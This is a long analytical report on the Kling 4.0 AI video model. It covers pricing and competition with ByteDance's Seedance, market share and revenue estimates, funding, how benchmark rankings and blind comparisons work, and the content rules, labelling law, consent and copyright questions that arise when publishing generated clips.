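| August and September | Seedance sellers offer up to 45% off version 2.0 and 12% off 2.5 |
| 28 September | Kling AI releases Kling 4.0 Flash |
| 8 October | Shengshu releases Vidu Q4 Preview, with offers from 0.09 yuan a second |

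Prices rose because computing power was short. When Seedance 2.0 opened to everyone, users waited 8 to 10 hours for a clip, according to 程. After complaints, ByteDance restored the member discount it had dropped, but days later it cut the credits included in memberships. One creator calculated that the price of a 15-second clip had risen from 0.65 yuan to as much as 5.03 yuan, including a fee for skipping the queue.

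ByteDance charged app users more and, two months later, offered developers a cheaper model. 程 explains this as a way to earn more from committed users and win over software companies, which bring large volumes and are slow to leave once they have built on a model.

Kling lost one competitor when OpenAI decided to close Sora in the spring, while ByteDance was adding Seedance 2.0 to its editing app CapCut for paying users in many countries, as *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* describes. Some of Sora's demand moved to Chinese services and gave Kling a temporary lift, 杨 reported for Wallstreetcn.

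The cost of running Sora may have been the reason. DoNews' *面对Seedance 2.5的野心，可灵如何选择应对？* (2026) cites rough estimates that Sora cost $15 million a day to run and that the app brought in $1.4 million over a year. The article doesn't name the analysts behind the estimates and confuses Sora 2 with the first Sora of 2024, so the exact amounts deserve little trust. But even if the running costs were a tenth of the estimate, the app would have lost a lot of money.

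高 and 陈 (2026) reported in *字节豆包日收入不足百万，Seedance毛利率达70%* that Seedance keeps 70% of its sales after the cost of servers and generation. Seedance 2.0 lists at about 1 yuan for a second of 720p video, so a second would cost ByteDance around 0.3 yuan. That casts doubt on 程's argument in July that 0.5 yuan a second was close to the lowest price that computing costs allow. The margin excludes training costs and depends on how fast ByteDance writes off its chips. Still, ByteDance has room to cut prices, and Kling AI would have to respond if it did.

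Customers have also become more careful. The main buyers in China are producers of AI short dramas, series of very short episodes that people watch on their phones. One producer told 钛媒体 that an ordinary AI short drama costs 50,000 to 80,000 yuan, and that generation may take up no more than a third of the total. For a 60,000-yuan series, that is at most 20,000 yuan, which buys about 213 minutes of 1080p video from Kling 4.0 at Muapi's price. If the producer keeps one take in four, that leaves about 53 minutes.

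Such budgets mattered less when the market was growing. But by September, several producers described layoffs and falling income per view, and many had begun to use Seedance only for the hardest shots and cheaper models for the rest. Kling gains when producers use it in place of Seedance, but it can lose simple shots to H3 or Vidu in the same way. Kling AI offers Flash to compete for those simple shots.

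### How large Kling's share is

In July, DoNews put Seedance at more than 80% of the market and Kling at about 14%. It credits the figures to a source called AI普瑞斯, which measured daily consumption. The article doesn't specify whether consumption means money or tokens, or which countries the figures cover.

The figures may come from the short-drama trade. One day earlier, 钛媒体's *可灵成不了Seedance* had published estimates from 新腕儿, a news outlet for that industry, that put daily income at about 40 million yuan for Seedance 2.0 and 7 million for Kling. If all other models together earned 3 million, their shares would be 80% for Seedance and 14% for Kling.

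The estimate of 7 million yuan a day for Kling is close to its average worldwide revenue in the first quarter of 2026. Kling earned about 70% of its 2025 revenue outside China, so 7 million is too high for China alone. But if the estimate covers the world, 6% is a very small share for all the other models combined, including Google's Veo and those of the American company Runway.

Kling's revenue averaged about 9.3 million yuan a day in the second quarter. With Seedance at 40 million, Kling's share of the two models' combined revenue is 19%, compared with 15% in the July estimate.

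Request counts show a similar pattern. In Muapi's *動画モデルランキング*, which doesn't yet include Kling 4.0, Seedance models account for 79% of requests for the ten most-used video models, and Kling 3.0 for 8%. The ranking covers about 18,000 requests on one reseller's platform, and a request can be for a long or short clip.

财新网's *中国半数token消耗靠AI短剧* (2026) pointed out in October that China lacks credible independent data even on which uses of AI consume the most tokens. Seedance was almost certainly far ahead of Kling before version 4.0, but any exact percentage is a guess. None of these figures covers the period after the API launch.

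### Kling's revenue and the third quarter

Kling grew very fast until the middle of 2026, then probably stopped growing for a quarter.

| Quarter | Revenue, million yuan | Growth over a year |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 150 | |
| Q2 2025 | 250 | |
| Q3 2025 | 300 | |
| Q4 2025 | 340 | |
| Q1 2026 | Over 650 | About 330% |
| Q2 2026 | Over 850 | About 240% |
| Q3 2026 | About 850, forecast | About 180% |

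The figures up to the first quarter of 2026 are from 钛媒体. The last two are from DoNews' *可灵增速放缓、高管离职、母公司转亏*, which takes the third-quarter figure from brokers' forecasts made before the results.

Kuaishou published those results on 19 November. Its revenue fell 11.1% to 31.6 billion yuan, and it made a net loss of about 960 million yuan after a profit of 4.5 billion a year earlier. The results summary in 第一财经's *快手Q3总收入316亿元，日活跃用户达4.17亿* (2026) does not list Kling's revenue separately. Chief executive Cheng Yixiao's opening remarks on Kling don't give a figure for it either. They cover the new model, a film festival and a competition for creators, according to the transcript in ITBear科技资讯's *快手科技 Kuaishou Technology 2026 年第三季度业绩电话会文字稿* (2026).

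Cheng said during the call that Kling's receipts had risen since the full release of 4.0 on 15 October (罗, 2026, *快手程一笑：Kling 4.0上线带动可灵AI流水提升*). He attributed the growth to API calls by business customers and subscriptions by professional creators, and said that both the number of users and the average payment per paying user were increasing.

He gave no amounts, so the API's contribution is unknown. Receipts also differ from revenue, because money from a prepaid package normally counts as receipts at once but as revenue only as the customer uses the units. If customers stock up on units because of a new model, receipts can therefore rise before they generate much video.

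The third quarter ended on 30 September, three weeks before the API launch, so the fourth-quarter results will be the first to include API sales of 4.0. 每日经济新闻's *快手三季报B面* (2026) reports that the API opened to businesses worldwide on 28 October, a week after the launch notice. That date may refer to a later stage of the gradual opening.

According to 第一财经, Wanqing is a Kuaishou platform, separate from Kling, that adapts and runs AI models for customers. Its revenue rose almost 90% in one quarter. DoNews wrongly attributes that growth to Kling by describing Wanqing as Kling's business with professional creators.

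### Funding, valuation and listing plans

Computing power is the main reason Kling needs outside money. Kuaishou plans to invest 26 billion yuan in 2026, up from about 11 billion the year before, largely in computing for Kling and its other large models. ByteDance plans to invest about 200 billion. Kuaishou spent most of its budget in the first half of the year, and 每日经济新闻 reports that it will now rent more of Kling's computing power instead of buying it. Renting spreads the cost, but each additional video then costs Kling money straight away, which makes very low API prices harder to sustain.

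In July, Kling AI raised nearly $3 billion from investors including Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, at a valuation of about $18 billion. The deal closed on 30 October and brought in about 19.8 billion yuan. Kuaishou kept about 68% of the shares, according to DoNews.

Press reports before the deal described the valuation as falling from $20 billion to $18 billion and then to $15 billion. The last two figures probably reflect the same valuation, because DoNews gave the $15 billion as the value before the new money, and adding $3 billion produces the final $18 billion.

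The valuation is about 35 times Kling's annual revenue at its second-quarter pace, and it exceeded the value of the parent company. Kuaishou's shares had lost more than 60% in a year and were worth about $17 billion in September, 杨 reported. Kuaishou's 68% stake in Kling would be worth about $12 billion at the July price, which leaves under $5 billion for a video platform with 417 million daily users. Stock market investors evidently valued Kling less than its new shareholders did, or expected the rest of Kuaishou to keep shrinking.

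The new AI funding carries obligations to buy back shares, which weigh on Kuaishou's finances, according to a broker's summary in 东方财富网's *【视频直播】快手2026年第三季度业绩电话会* (2026). Such clauses usually let investors sell their shares back if a company doesn't list in time, and 程 reports a firm deadline of 2031 for Kling.

The company may list much sooner. Press reports in July described a funding document under which Kling would complete its restructuring in 2026 and apply for a listing in early 2027. 杨 names Hong Kong as the expected location. If Kling keeps to that timetable, the listing documents should show its API income and costs separately for the first time.

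## Judging quality against rival models

Kling 4.0 is among the leading video models in public comparisons, but not clearly at the top. In a November test with identical prompts, ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 did better than Kling 4.0 in most scenes. Rankings based on large blind votes would be stronger evidence, but where Kling 4.0 and Flash place in them is unconfirmed.

### How a preference rating works

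The best-known rankings come from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, and Arena, formerly called LMArena. In both, people vote without knowing which model they are judging. On Artificial Analysis' *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)*, a voter watches two videos made from the same prompt and picks the better one.

Choosing between two videos gives more consistent answers than scoring each one separately. *AIGV-Assessor* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with 20 observers. Sixteen rated one video "excellent" and 15 rated the other "excellent", so the two seemed about equal. But when the observers had to choose between them, all 20 preferred the same video.

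The votes then become Elo ratings, a system that comes from chess. If models A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected share of votes for A is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Only the gap between two models' ratings matters. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-T2V v2.1 (Open Weights)*, a ranking of downloadable models, MiniMax H3 has 1,159 points and Pika H3 Flex has 1,124. With that 35-point gap, voters would be expected to prefer MiniMax H3 in about 55% of comparisons, calculated as 1 / (1 + 10^(−35/400)). A 300-point gap corresponds to 85%, according to PonPon's *AI Video Benchmarks Explained*.

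The ratings also have margins of error, 13 points for H3 and 14 for its rival. If the errors are independent, the margin for the gap is √(13² + 14²), or about 19 points. The true gap is then probably between 16 and 54 points, equivalent to an H3 win rate of 52% to 58%. PonPon calls gaps of up to 30 to 50 points essentially ties. That is a sensible rule for choosing a model, although H3's lead is probably real.

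Ratings from different rankings can't be compared. The model LTX-2.3 Pro scored 958 points in an older Artificial Analysis ranking and 885 in version 2.1. The drop doesn't mean the model got worse, because the set of competing models had changed.

### Kling's place in the rankings

The older Artificial Analysis ranking, from about May or June 2026, includes Kling 3.0 but not 4.0. It still helps show what voters liked and disliked about Kling.

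| Text to video | Seedance 2.0 | Kling 3.0, 1080p | Expected share for Seedance |
|---|---|---|---|
| With sound | 1,211 ±9 | 1,093 ±9 | 66% |
| Without sound | 1,273 | 1,250 | 53% |

Voters rated the two models almost equally without sound but clearly preferred Seedance with sound, which fits the speech problems that Liu and colleagues measured in Kling 3.0. Better sound could therefore help Kling 4.0 in these votes more than longer clips would.

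Resolution made almost no difference to Kling 3.0's rating. With sound, it scored 1,093 points at 1080p and 1,087 at 720p, a gap well within the margins of error. This is mildly encouraging for Flash, which is limited to 720p, but Flash is a different model and needs its own rating.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-I2V v1.1* ranks models that make video from a picture. As of October or later, the top three, including FLUX 3 Max and Seedance 2.5, were nearly tied at 1,138 to 1,140 points, with margins of error of 15 to 17 points. Kling 4.0 isn't among the three models listed as added in the previous 30 days.

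Arena's ranking gives only indirect evidence of Kling 4.0's quality. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary from the Chinese technology site IT之家, covers votes up to 15 November. Its overview of Chinese video models ranks Seedance 2.0 and 2.5 sixth and seventh and Alibaba's Wan 3.0 eighth, but doesn't mention Kling. Kling 4.0 was probably lower or didn't yet have the minimum number of votes Arena requires before it lists a new model.

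SuperCLUE, a Chinese benchmark that gives scores instead of counting votes, was also still using the older Kling. 快科技's *中国AI视频模型比拼* (2026) reports its results of 23 October for video made from a picture:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| MiniMax H3 | 71.46 |
| Wan 3.0 | 66.63 |
| Seedance 2.5 | 64.63 |
| Kling 3.0 Pro | 64.06 |

SuperCLUE treats gaps of less than one point as ties, so Kling 3.0 was level with Seedance 2.5. But Seedance got zero points for tasks it couldn't complete because of content filters or limits on showing real people. That makes the score a poor measure of picture quality, though refused prompts are still a problem for customers.

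A model can lose a high ranking within weeks. Wan 3.0 entered Arena's top three in early September, as IT之家 reported, and was eighth ten weeks later. Kling 2.5 Turbo led both the text-to-video and image-to-video rankings at Artificial Analysis in October 2025, according to Kling AI (2025). By the following spring, Kling 2.6 was 17th for text to video with sound.

A live ranking helps you judge Kling 4.0 only if the entry is for that version, not 3.0, and the category matches your task. For a talking character made from a portrait, you need the image-to-video ranking with sound. The margin of error matters most for a newly added model, because it has few votes.

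### The same prompts for four models

The most detailed comparison that includes Kling 4.0 is 魏's *实测｜想做AI视频，不知道用哪款模型？我们帮你测完了* (2026), published on DoNews on 15 November. 魏 gave the same prompts to Kling 4.0, Seedance 2.5, Wan 3.0 and Vidu Q4 Preview. The table covers seven of the scenes.

| Scene | Best result | What happened with Kling 4.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Office fight | Seedance | Good punches, but the glasses flew off unnaturally and their clear lenses broke into black pieces |
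| Sudden changes of emotion | Seedance | Good overall, with too much distortion in the face at the happiest moment |
| Market stall from several references | Wan | The base of the scales turned green and the number on the display changed |
| Dance with nine moves | Seedance | One move was missing, and a toy gun floated out of the dancer's jacket |
| Eating spaghetti | No clear winner | Natural movement, but the fork never wound up the pasta as the prompt asked |
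| Newton's cradle | Kling | Believable speed and no errors in the later swings |
| Lighter moving around a face | Seedance | Good at first, then the light on the face changed a second too late |

Seedance was best in four of the seven scenes and Kling in one. In Kling's fight and dance scenes, the movement was mostly convincing, but objects changed or behaved strangely, which matters more for a product video than for a dance clip.

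The test has limits. As far as the article shows, 魏 knew which model had made each clip, and the number of attempts isn't given. Another attempt could have included the missing dance move or gotten the Newton's cradle wrong. The timed prompts also stop at 15 seconds, so they don't test the second half of a 30-second take.

The Decoder reached a similar result in October, according to gen-ai.news' *Kling AI drops version 4.0 with stereo audio, multilingual lip sync* (2026). Kling 4.0 was competitive with Wan 3.0 and Seedance 2.5 but had no clear lead. The summary doesn't include who chose the clips or how many there were. It suggests that progress in video models may be slowing, because new versions used to beat their rivals by a visible margin. But the result could also be close because all three companies are improving at the same speed.

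### Which features were new

Seedance 2.5 had offered 30-second takes through its API since 7 August, according to IT之家's *字节 Seedance 2.5 视频模型 API 上线，原生支持 30 秒视频直出* (2026). Kling 4.0's API, which also offers them, followed almost eleven weeks later. Wan 3.0 also makes clips of up to 30 seconds and accepts text, images, audio and video as input, according to Build Fast with AI.

| | Kling 4.0 | Seedance 2.5 | Vidu Q4 Preview |
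|---|---|---|---|
| Longest clip | 30 seconds | 30 seconds | 16 seconds |
| References | 15 in total | 50 in total | 15 images and 3 audio clips |
| Languages | 9 named | More than 10 | Not specified |
| 4K | Listed by Kuaishou, not offered everywhere | Through the API since 16 November | Yes |

The figures for Vidu come from 钛媒体 and, for clip length, from 魏.

Kling used to lead Seedance on resolution. When rgb.ir's *Seedance 2.5 or Kling 3* compared the two, Seedance 2.5 stopped at 720p and Kling 3.0 already offered 4K. ByteDance's 4K API removed that advantage in November, at least in the published specifications. Kling 4.0 still accepts far fewer references than Seedance. Its limit of fifteen is plenty for one baker and one shop, but a scene with eight characters, their costumes and several props could need more.

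gen-ai.news' *Best AI Video Generation Models in 2026* (2026) summarises a November ranking by the technology site MarkTechPost, which treats sound as a basic expectation and 15 to 30 seconds as the standard clip length.

Kling 4.0's support for ten keyframes is the feature most likely to be new. IT之家 mentions nothing similar in its short notice about Seedance 2.5, but it could easily have left such a feature out. 10-bit HDR could also set Kling apart once customers can reliably use it.

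LibTV and TapNow were launch partners for both Seedance 2.5 and Kling 4.0, so if you already work in either platform, you can probably compare the two models without opening another account.

### Early reviews and film-makers' endorsements

The technology site 爱范儿 got early access and published a very positive test, *可灵4.0首发实测，国产AI视频再次掀桌？* (2026), on 29 September. Its reviewers chose the scenes themselves, including a sword fight in a bamboo forest, a chase across rooftops and a tense family dinner with Cantonese dialogue. They praised the stable camera, the consistent faces and the lip movements in the dinner scene.

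The review doesn't show the same scenes from a rival model or say how many attempts each clip took. It also presents 10-bit HDR as available in Kling 4.0, although Kling AI had marked the feature "coming soon" the day before. A tag on the review names Kling, which doesn't prove sponsorship. But the review reads much like the company's own publicity and deserves less weight than 魏's comparison, which reports faults in all four models.

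Endorsements from film-makers need similar caution. Kim Sung-su's train scene, which Kling AI picked for its publicity, shows that an experienced director could get something worth using, but not how many clips he threw away or how much editing the scene needed.

爱范儿 also mentions *纸手机* ("Paper Phone"), a short film that two young creators made with Kling 3.0 Omni. It has had more than 100 million plays, but this is weak evidence of Kling 4.0's quality because the creators used the previous model and the audience was responding to the story as well as the picture.

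The release text that 杨 published says professionals need a model that delivers key shots reliably, not one that occasionally produces a stunning picture. That is a good standard for judging Kling 4.0, but Kling AI hasn't published how often such shots succeed, which it would need to do to show that the model meets it.

### What short preference tests miss

A vote between two short clips can't show whether a face stays the same for 30 seconds. The older Artificial Analysis ranking included Google's Veo 3.1, which makes clips of 8 seconds before any extension, according to WaveSpeedAI's *Best AI Video Generator 2026* (2026). Comparing Kling with clips of that length therefore doesn't test the last 20 seconds of a long Kling take.

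The rankings don't test control through keyframes either, because voters judge videos made from a text prompt or a single source image. A model could miss four of your five keyframes and still rank well if its videos look good.

A win also doesn't mean that the clip is usable. If two models both give the baker six fingers, the clip with nicer light wins the vote, but you would still throw both away.

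### How to run your own test

A manageable way to start comparing Kling 4.0 and Seedance 2.5 is to run ten prompts three times on each model, which gives you 30 clips from each. If every clip were 30 seconds long at 720p, the Kling clips would cost about $141 at Muapi's price, so you may want to use long takes for only a few prompts.

1. Write all ten prompts before you generate anything, and base them on videos you actually need.
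2. Use the same length, aspect ratio, resolution and source images for both models.
3. Generate three clips per prompt with each model. Don't improve the prompt in between, and count a refusal as a failed attempt.
4. Ask someone else to give the files random names, bring them to the same volume and crop out any watermarks.
5. Watch each clip on its own and mark it as usable or unusable, with a short reason.
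6. Then watch the clips in pairs, one from each model for the same prompt, and choose the better one. The order should be random.

Steps 5 and 6 measure different things. You can use the share of usable clips to estimate what the work will cost, and the paired choices show which model you prefer when both produce something.

It helps to decide in advance what "usable" means. WaveSpeedAI, which sells access to video models, checks movement, identity, agreement with the prompt and sound. A clip passes only if all four are good. The scenes from earlier in this report could have these rules:

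| Scene | Usable if |
|---|---|
| Baker, 30 seconds | Her face and apron match at the start and end, and all four beats happen in order |
| Lamp with five keyframes | The frames at 3, 6 and 9 seconds match their images, and the lamp's shape stays the same |
| Baker and courier | Each line comes from the right mouth, with no wrong word that changes the meaning |

If the other model doesn't accept five keyframes, it's better to leave the lamp out of the paired comparison and record only Kling's share of usable clips. Giving both models just the first and last frames would be fair, but it wouldn't test the feature you may be paying for.

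The written reasons from step 5 show which faults keep coming back.

### How much 30 comparisons can show

Suppose Kling wins 18 of the 30 pairs. That is 60%, which looks like a clear preference, but the result is compatible with anything from a small disadvantage to a large lead. With p as the share of wins, n as the number of comparisons and z = 1.96, a standard formula for the 95% range is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

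| Result | Share of wins | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 18 of 30 | 60% | 42% to 75% |
| 21 of 30 | 70% | 52% to 83% |
| 60 of 100 | 60% | 50% to 69% |

With 30 comparisons, a model needs at least 21 wins before the whole range of plausible win rates is above 50%. A test of this size can detect only a big difference. Confirming a true win rate of 55%, like the one between H3 and its rival, would take roughly 400 comparisons.

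Even these ranges are a little too narrow for ten prompts with three attempts each. If a prompt suits one model, that model will probably win all three pairs, so the 30 results aren't fully independent. Testing thirty different prompts would be a better way to tell which model is stronger overall, but it wouldn't show how often the same prompt succeeds across repeated attempts.

The share of usable clips has the same problem. If you can use 15 of 30 clips from one model and 9 of 30 from the other, the difference could still be due to chance. If the counts are 20 and 9, it probably isn't. When the result is close, you can run more attempts on the scenes you make most often, or choose based on price and the features you need.

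## Clearing a clip for publication

Publishing a clip can violate Kling's rules, a labelling law or someone else's rights, even if the clip passes every quality check. Kling AI's contracts leave nearly all of that risk with the customer.

### What Kling refuses

Kling AI's *Community Guidelines* (2026) took effect on 8 September and already applied when 4.0 came out. The bans include sexual content, terrorism, glorified violence, fraud and anything that sexualises or endangers a child, even an invented one. A few other bans can affect ordinary commercial projects. Users may not show minors with alcohol or tobacco, turn the victims of a real disaster into entertainment, invent a brand partnership or imitate a brand's official promotional material. A rebuilt advertisement therefore must not look as if the original brand had made it.

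Kling AI moderates content through automatic checks, human review and user reports. It doesn't specify which checks run on the prompt, the uploaded files and the finished video. When a task fails, the API may give a reason as vague as "content risk control", so you may not learn whether the problem was in the prompt, an upload or the output. That example comes from *Image Generation*, Kling AI's documentation for its image models.

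Resellers can add their own filter. Runware's *KlingAI 2.0 Master*, which covers a much older model, lists a safety check for key frames or every frame. The check is off by default, so you can't assume that a reseller has checked anything.

The penalties matter most to companies that build Kling into a product. Kling AI can close an account without notice or a refund, and any prepaid units would presumably be lost. If all your customers' prompts run through one account, one persistent abuser could stop the service for everyone. It helps to screen prompts before sending them and to record which customer ordered each task.

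The technology site TechCrunch ran the best-known test of Kling's political censorship in July 2024, on an early version of the model. Prompts about democracy in China, the Tiananmen Square protests and President Xi Jinping walking down a street produced only a vague error message. The filter seemed to check mainly the text of the prompt, because the model would animate a portrait of Xi if the prompt didn't name him. That was more than two years before 4.0, and no published test seems to cover the new model.

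Atlas Cloud, a vendor of AI services, reports that Kling blocks content involving protests, territorial disputes or criticism of governments. This is weak evidence, since the vendor relied on the April 2026 terms and on community tests it doesn't identify. Kling AI's September guidelines, which it presents as a matter of safety and legal compliance, mention none of these subjects. They ban incitement to overthrow a lawful government by violence, false information meant to disrupt elections, and anything that endangers "national security or social stability". That last ban is broad enough to cover a peaceful protest, so a documentary team should try its most sensitive scenes before it commits to Kling.

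### Labelling duties in China and the EU

A visible label shows viewers that AI made a clip, and a hidden mark lets software detect this. China's rules on labelling AI-generated content, in force since 1 September 2025, and Article 50 of the EU's AI Act use both, but they assign responsibility for them differently.

| | China | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of the model | Adds a visible label and hidden metadata | Marks the output so that software can detect it |
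| Platform that shows the clip | Checks the metadata and labels the clip | No duty if it only hosts the clip |
| Publisher | Declares the clip as AI-generated and uses the platform's label | Discloses deep fakes to viewers |

In China, a provider may leave out the visible label if the user requests it and accepts the duty to add one. A platform labels the clip as AI-generated if the metadata confirms it, as possibly AI-generated if only the publisher declares it, and as suspected AI-generated if the platform finds other traces. It is unclear whether Kling AI adds the Chinese marks to files for customers abroad, who contract with a company in Singapore.

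Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, as the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) confirm. A July amendment gave providers of systems already on the market before that date until 2 December to add hidden marks, according to *AI Act*, the European Parliament's press release on the vote. Both dates have passed, so the marking requirement now applies to Kling 4.0, which came out after 2 August, even if it counts as a new version of an older system.

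The extra time didn't apply to publishers, who have had to disclose deep fakes since August. Clips in circulation before 2 August don't need a hidden mark, according to the law firm Cobalt, but the Commission recommends adding one where technically feasible.

The Act also covers providers based outside the EU if they offer their systems there, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026).

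The publisher's duty under the Act applies to a "deployer", which PPC Land, a marketing news site, describes as an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority for professional purposes. The duty can cover a shop's advertisement, but it doesn't cover a private holiday clip.

According to a summary by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, the Commission defines a deep fake as AI-made or altered pictures, sound or video that resemble an existing person, object, place, entity or event and would falsely appear to be real. An invented baker in an invented street probably doesn't qualify, but the desk lamp might, because it is a real product and viewers could mistake the clip for ordinary footage of it. Adding a short label takes little effort in that case, and the Commission offers free icons.

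Works that are evidently artistic, satirical or fictional need only a disclosure that doesn't spoil the work, such as a line in the credits. The legal publisher Mondaq notes in its account of the draft guidelines that this exception doesn't cover ambiguous cases. An advertisement in the style of a news report probably wouldn't qualify.

According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya, a client may not count as a deployer if it only orders an advertisement from an agency and doesn't control how the agency uses AI. That is harder to argue for a client that chooses the reference faces and approves each prompt.

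### Which marks the file carries

A file from the API may have no visible watermark. In Kling AI's image documentation, the `watermark_info` field controls whether the server also makes a watermarked copy, with its own download address. Alibaba Cloud has a similar setting for Kling 3.0 video, but *Kling-v3-Omni/多模态视频生成*, from another reseller, now.cn, lists watermarks as not yet supported. None of these pages covers 4.0, so you'll need to check a test file from your platform.

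Kling's watermark is a brand logo, not a label that identifies the clip as AI-generated. Under Kling AI's *Terms of Paid Service* (2026), members may remove the logo, while other users must show the Kling name on or near the clip. The September guidelines ban users from removing or hiding AI labels without authorisation. Members who remove the logo still need an AI label wherever the law requires one.

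The image documentation lists no setting for adding hidden data about a file's origin. The EU has a voluntary code of practice for providers on such marking, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). Providers that sign it use several layers of marking, including digitally signed metadata, according to Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). It is unconfirmed whether Kling AI has signed.

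Marks differ in how well they survive editing. Metadata is information attached to the file, and many editing programs drop it when they export. Screen recordings and social media uploads can lose it too. An invisible watermark is a faint pattern in the picture itself, so it can survive compression and some cropping, though heavier edits may destroy it. If you join four takes into a 2-minute scene, it is safest to assume the metadata is gone until you have checked.

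A free program such as ExifTool shows the metadata of the original and the exported file. A viewer for Content Credentials, a widely used format, shows any signed data about the clip's origin. Neither tool can rule out an invisible watermark, because detecting one usually requires software from the company that added it. The original download is worth keeping because it is better evidence of the clip's origin than an edited copy.

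### Consent for faces and voices

Kling AI requires users to get valid consent from anyone whose personal information they upload or receive in a video. The user alone is responsible if that consent is missing.

The consent also has to cover how Kling AI handles the upload. Under its *Terms of Service* (2026), the company may use uploaded material to promote its services and train its AI models. Users can revoke this permission by email, but the terms don't specify what happens to models already trained on the material. In the same terms, the company treats uploads as non-confidential and tells users not to upload anything confidential. A separate contract with Kling AI may set different terms.

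An actor who agreed to appear in one bakery advertisement hasn't necessarily agreed to the use of their likeness in AI-generated video. A useful permission form names Kling and the platform, describes the scenes and languages, and sets an end date. It should also specify who will delete the saved element afterwards, since anyone with account access could use it to make new scenes with the actor's face.

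A voice sample needs separate permission from the speaker, even if you own the recording. In 2024, the Beijing Internet Court awarded a voice actor 250,000 yuan over an AI voice made from her recordings. It found that owning the rights to the recordings didn't include the right to imitate her voice with AI.

The voice in a clip is worth checking even when you supplied only a photo, because it could resemble the person's real voice. In February 2026, a well-known Chinese video maker uploaded only a picture of his face to ByteDance's Seedance 2.0, and the model generated a voice very similar to his own. ByteDance then suspended the use of real people's pictures as references.

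Kling has drawn similar criticism. In January 2026, videos made with its motion control spread widely because they turned a creator into actors from the series *Stranger Things* while keeping his movements. The creator presented them as a demonstration, but the same method would work for fraud. Replacing the people in an existing video is also the most popular use of references, according to 数字生命卡兹克, who did it with Kling 4.0 in the October review. Such a swap can involve the rights of the person removed, the person added and whoever filmed the original clip.

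Since 2 December, the EU has also banned AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their explicit consent, according to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. The ban covers using such systems as well as selling them.

The simplest option is an invented face with a generated voice. Even then, an image search for the face can reveal an accidental resemblance to a real person.

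### A lift fight that is easy to make

The reviewer 数字生命卡兹克 wanted to pay homage to the lift fight in the second *Captain America* film. They used AI to make two images of the same setting, gave them to Kling 4.0 as references and described the fight in a few sentences. The hero wears a dark jacket and a wine-red hoodie. The prompt names neither the film nor the character, so a filter for protected names would have found nothing in the text.

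A clip isn't safe to publish just because Kling generated it. Kling AI states in its paid terms that providing the service doesn't mean it recognises the material as lawful. Its guidelines also ban adapting other people's content without permission.

Copyright doesn't protect the idea of a man fighting several attackers in a lift, but it can protect how a particular film shows it, including the set design, the order of the moves and the camera work. The new hero and clothes make the clip less similar to the film, but the images were meant to copy the setting. How close the clip comes to the film is a question for a lawyer, and the answer may depend on the country and how the clip is used. Showing it in a review of a video model is easier to defend than using it to sell trainers.

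If you want a similar scene for an advertisement, you can keep the idea and replace the rest by designing your own lift, planning different moves and writing the prompt without the film open next to you. It is safer not to use stills from the film, or AI images that imitate them, as references. The Lord of the Rings test carries a more direct risk because the reviewer uploaded part of the film. Under Kling AI's terms, users promise that they have the rights to everything they upload.

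### What the studios and the model makers argue

The lift scene belongs to Marvel, a Disney company, and Disney has already taken action against several makers of AI models. In September 2025, Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery sued MiniMax in California. They accused the company of copying their films to build its video service Hailuo and of letting users generate their characters. They also objected to MiniMax advertising Hailuo as a "Hollywood studio in your pocket". MiniMax didn't comment when the studios filed the suit.

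The complaints about Seedance followed in February 2026, after a realistic AI video of Tom Cruise fighting Brad Pitt spread online. In a letter, Disney accused ByteDance of supplying the model with a pirated library of Disney characters, including Marvel's. ByteDance replied that it respected intellectual property and was strengthening its safeguards.

Midjourney, an image and video company the same studios sued in 2025, has given a fuller defence. It argues that training on copyrighted works is fair use, an exception in US law, and that its terms forbid users from infringing other people's rights.

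Neither argument helps the publisher much. A court could decide that a company was allowed to train on a film and still find that a particular clip copies it. The argument about user terms even shifts responsibility towards the person who wrote the prompt. These cases are about other companies' models, but Kling users face the same question of whether a clip they publish copies someone else's work.

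### What Kling's terms give you

Kling AI doesn't claim ownership of the videos. Its terms assign the rights to the user or to whoever holds them under the applicable law, but there may be no rights to assign. The US Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that prompts alone don't give a person enough control to be the author of the result. A competitor might therefore be free to copy a purely generated clip in the United States, although copyright can still protect your own script, editing and recorded sound. A Beijing court, however, recognised copyright in an AI-generated picture in 2023.

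The right to use a clip commercially depends on the contract:

- The general terms forbid commercial use of the output without written permission. They also ban building the service into another product, which is the usual purpose of an API.
- The paid terms allow members to use their output commercially, except to develop or offer products that compete with Kling.
- Kling AI's *Terms of API Paid Service* (2024) take priority over the general terms when the two conflict. API customers should look there for their commercial rights, in the current version, and not rely on the clause for members.

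If someone sues over a clip, Kling AI offers little protection. Under the general terms, it doesn't guarantee that the output is free of infringement, and users must cover Kling AI's costs if their content leads to a claim. It limits its liability to what the customer paid in the past six months. A customer whose only payment was $5,670 for the prepaid package could recover at most that amount, while a US court can award up to $150,000 for each wilfully infringed work.

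### When the clip came through another platform

Using Kling through a third-party platform adds another contract and often another set of rules. Someone who uses Kling in Firefly, for example, also has to follow Adobe's *Generative AI User Guidelines* (2026), and Adobe can disable the accounts of users who break them. Adobe offers Kling only to individual subscribers, so companies on its team or enterprise plans need another way to use the model.

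| Party | What it mainly answers for |
|---|---|
| Kling AI | Its filters and the hidden mark that EU law requires |
| Third-party platform | Its own rules, the commercial rights it sells you and any marks it removes |
| You as the publisher | Consent, copyright, the accuracy of the clip and the visible label |
| Site that shows the clip | Handling complaints and, in China, checking for marks |

Contracts can move costs between these parties, but a film studio or an actor can still make a claim against the publisher. Before paying for a platform, you can ask whether it grants commercial rights to Kling's output, preserves hidden marks and covers legal claims.

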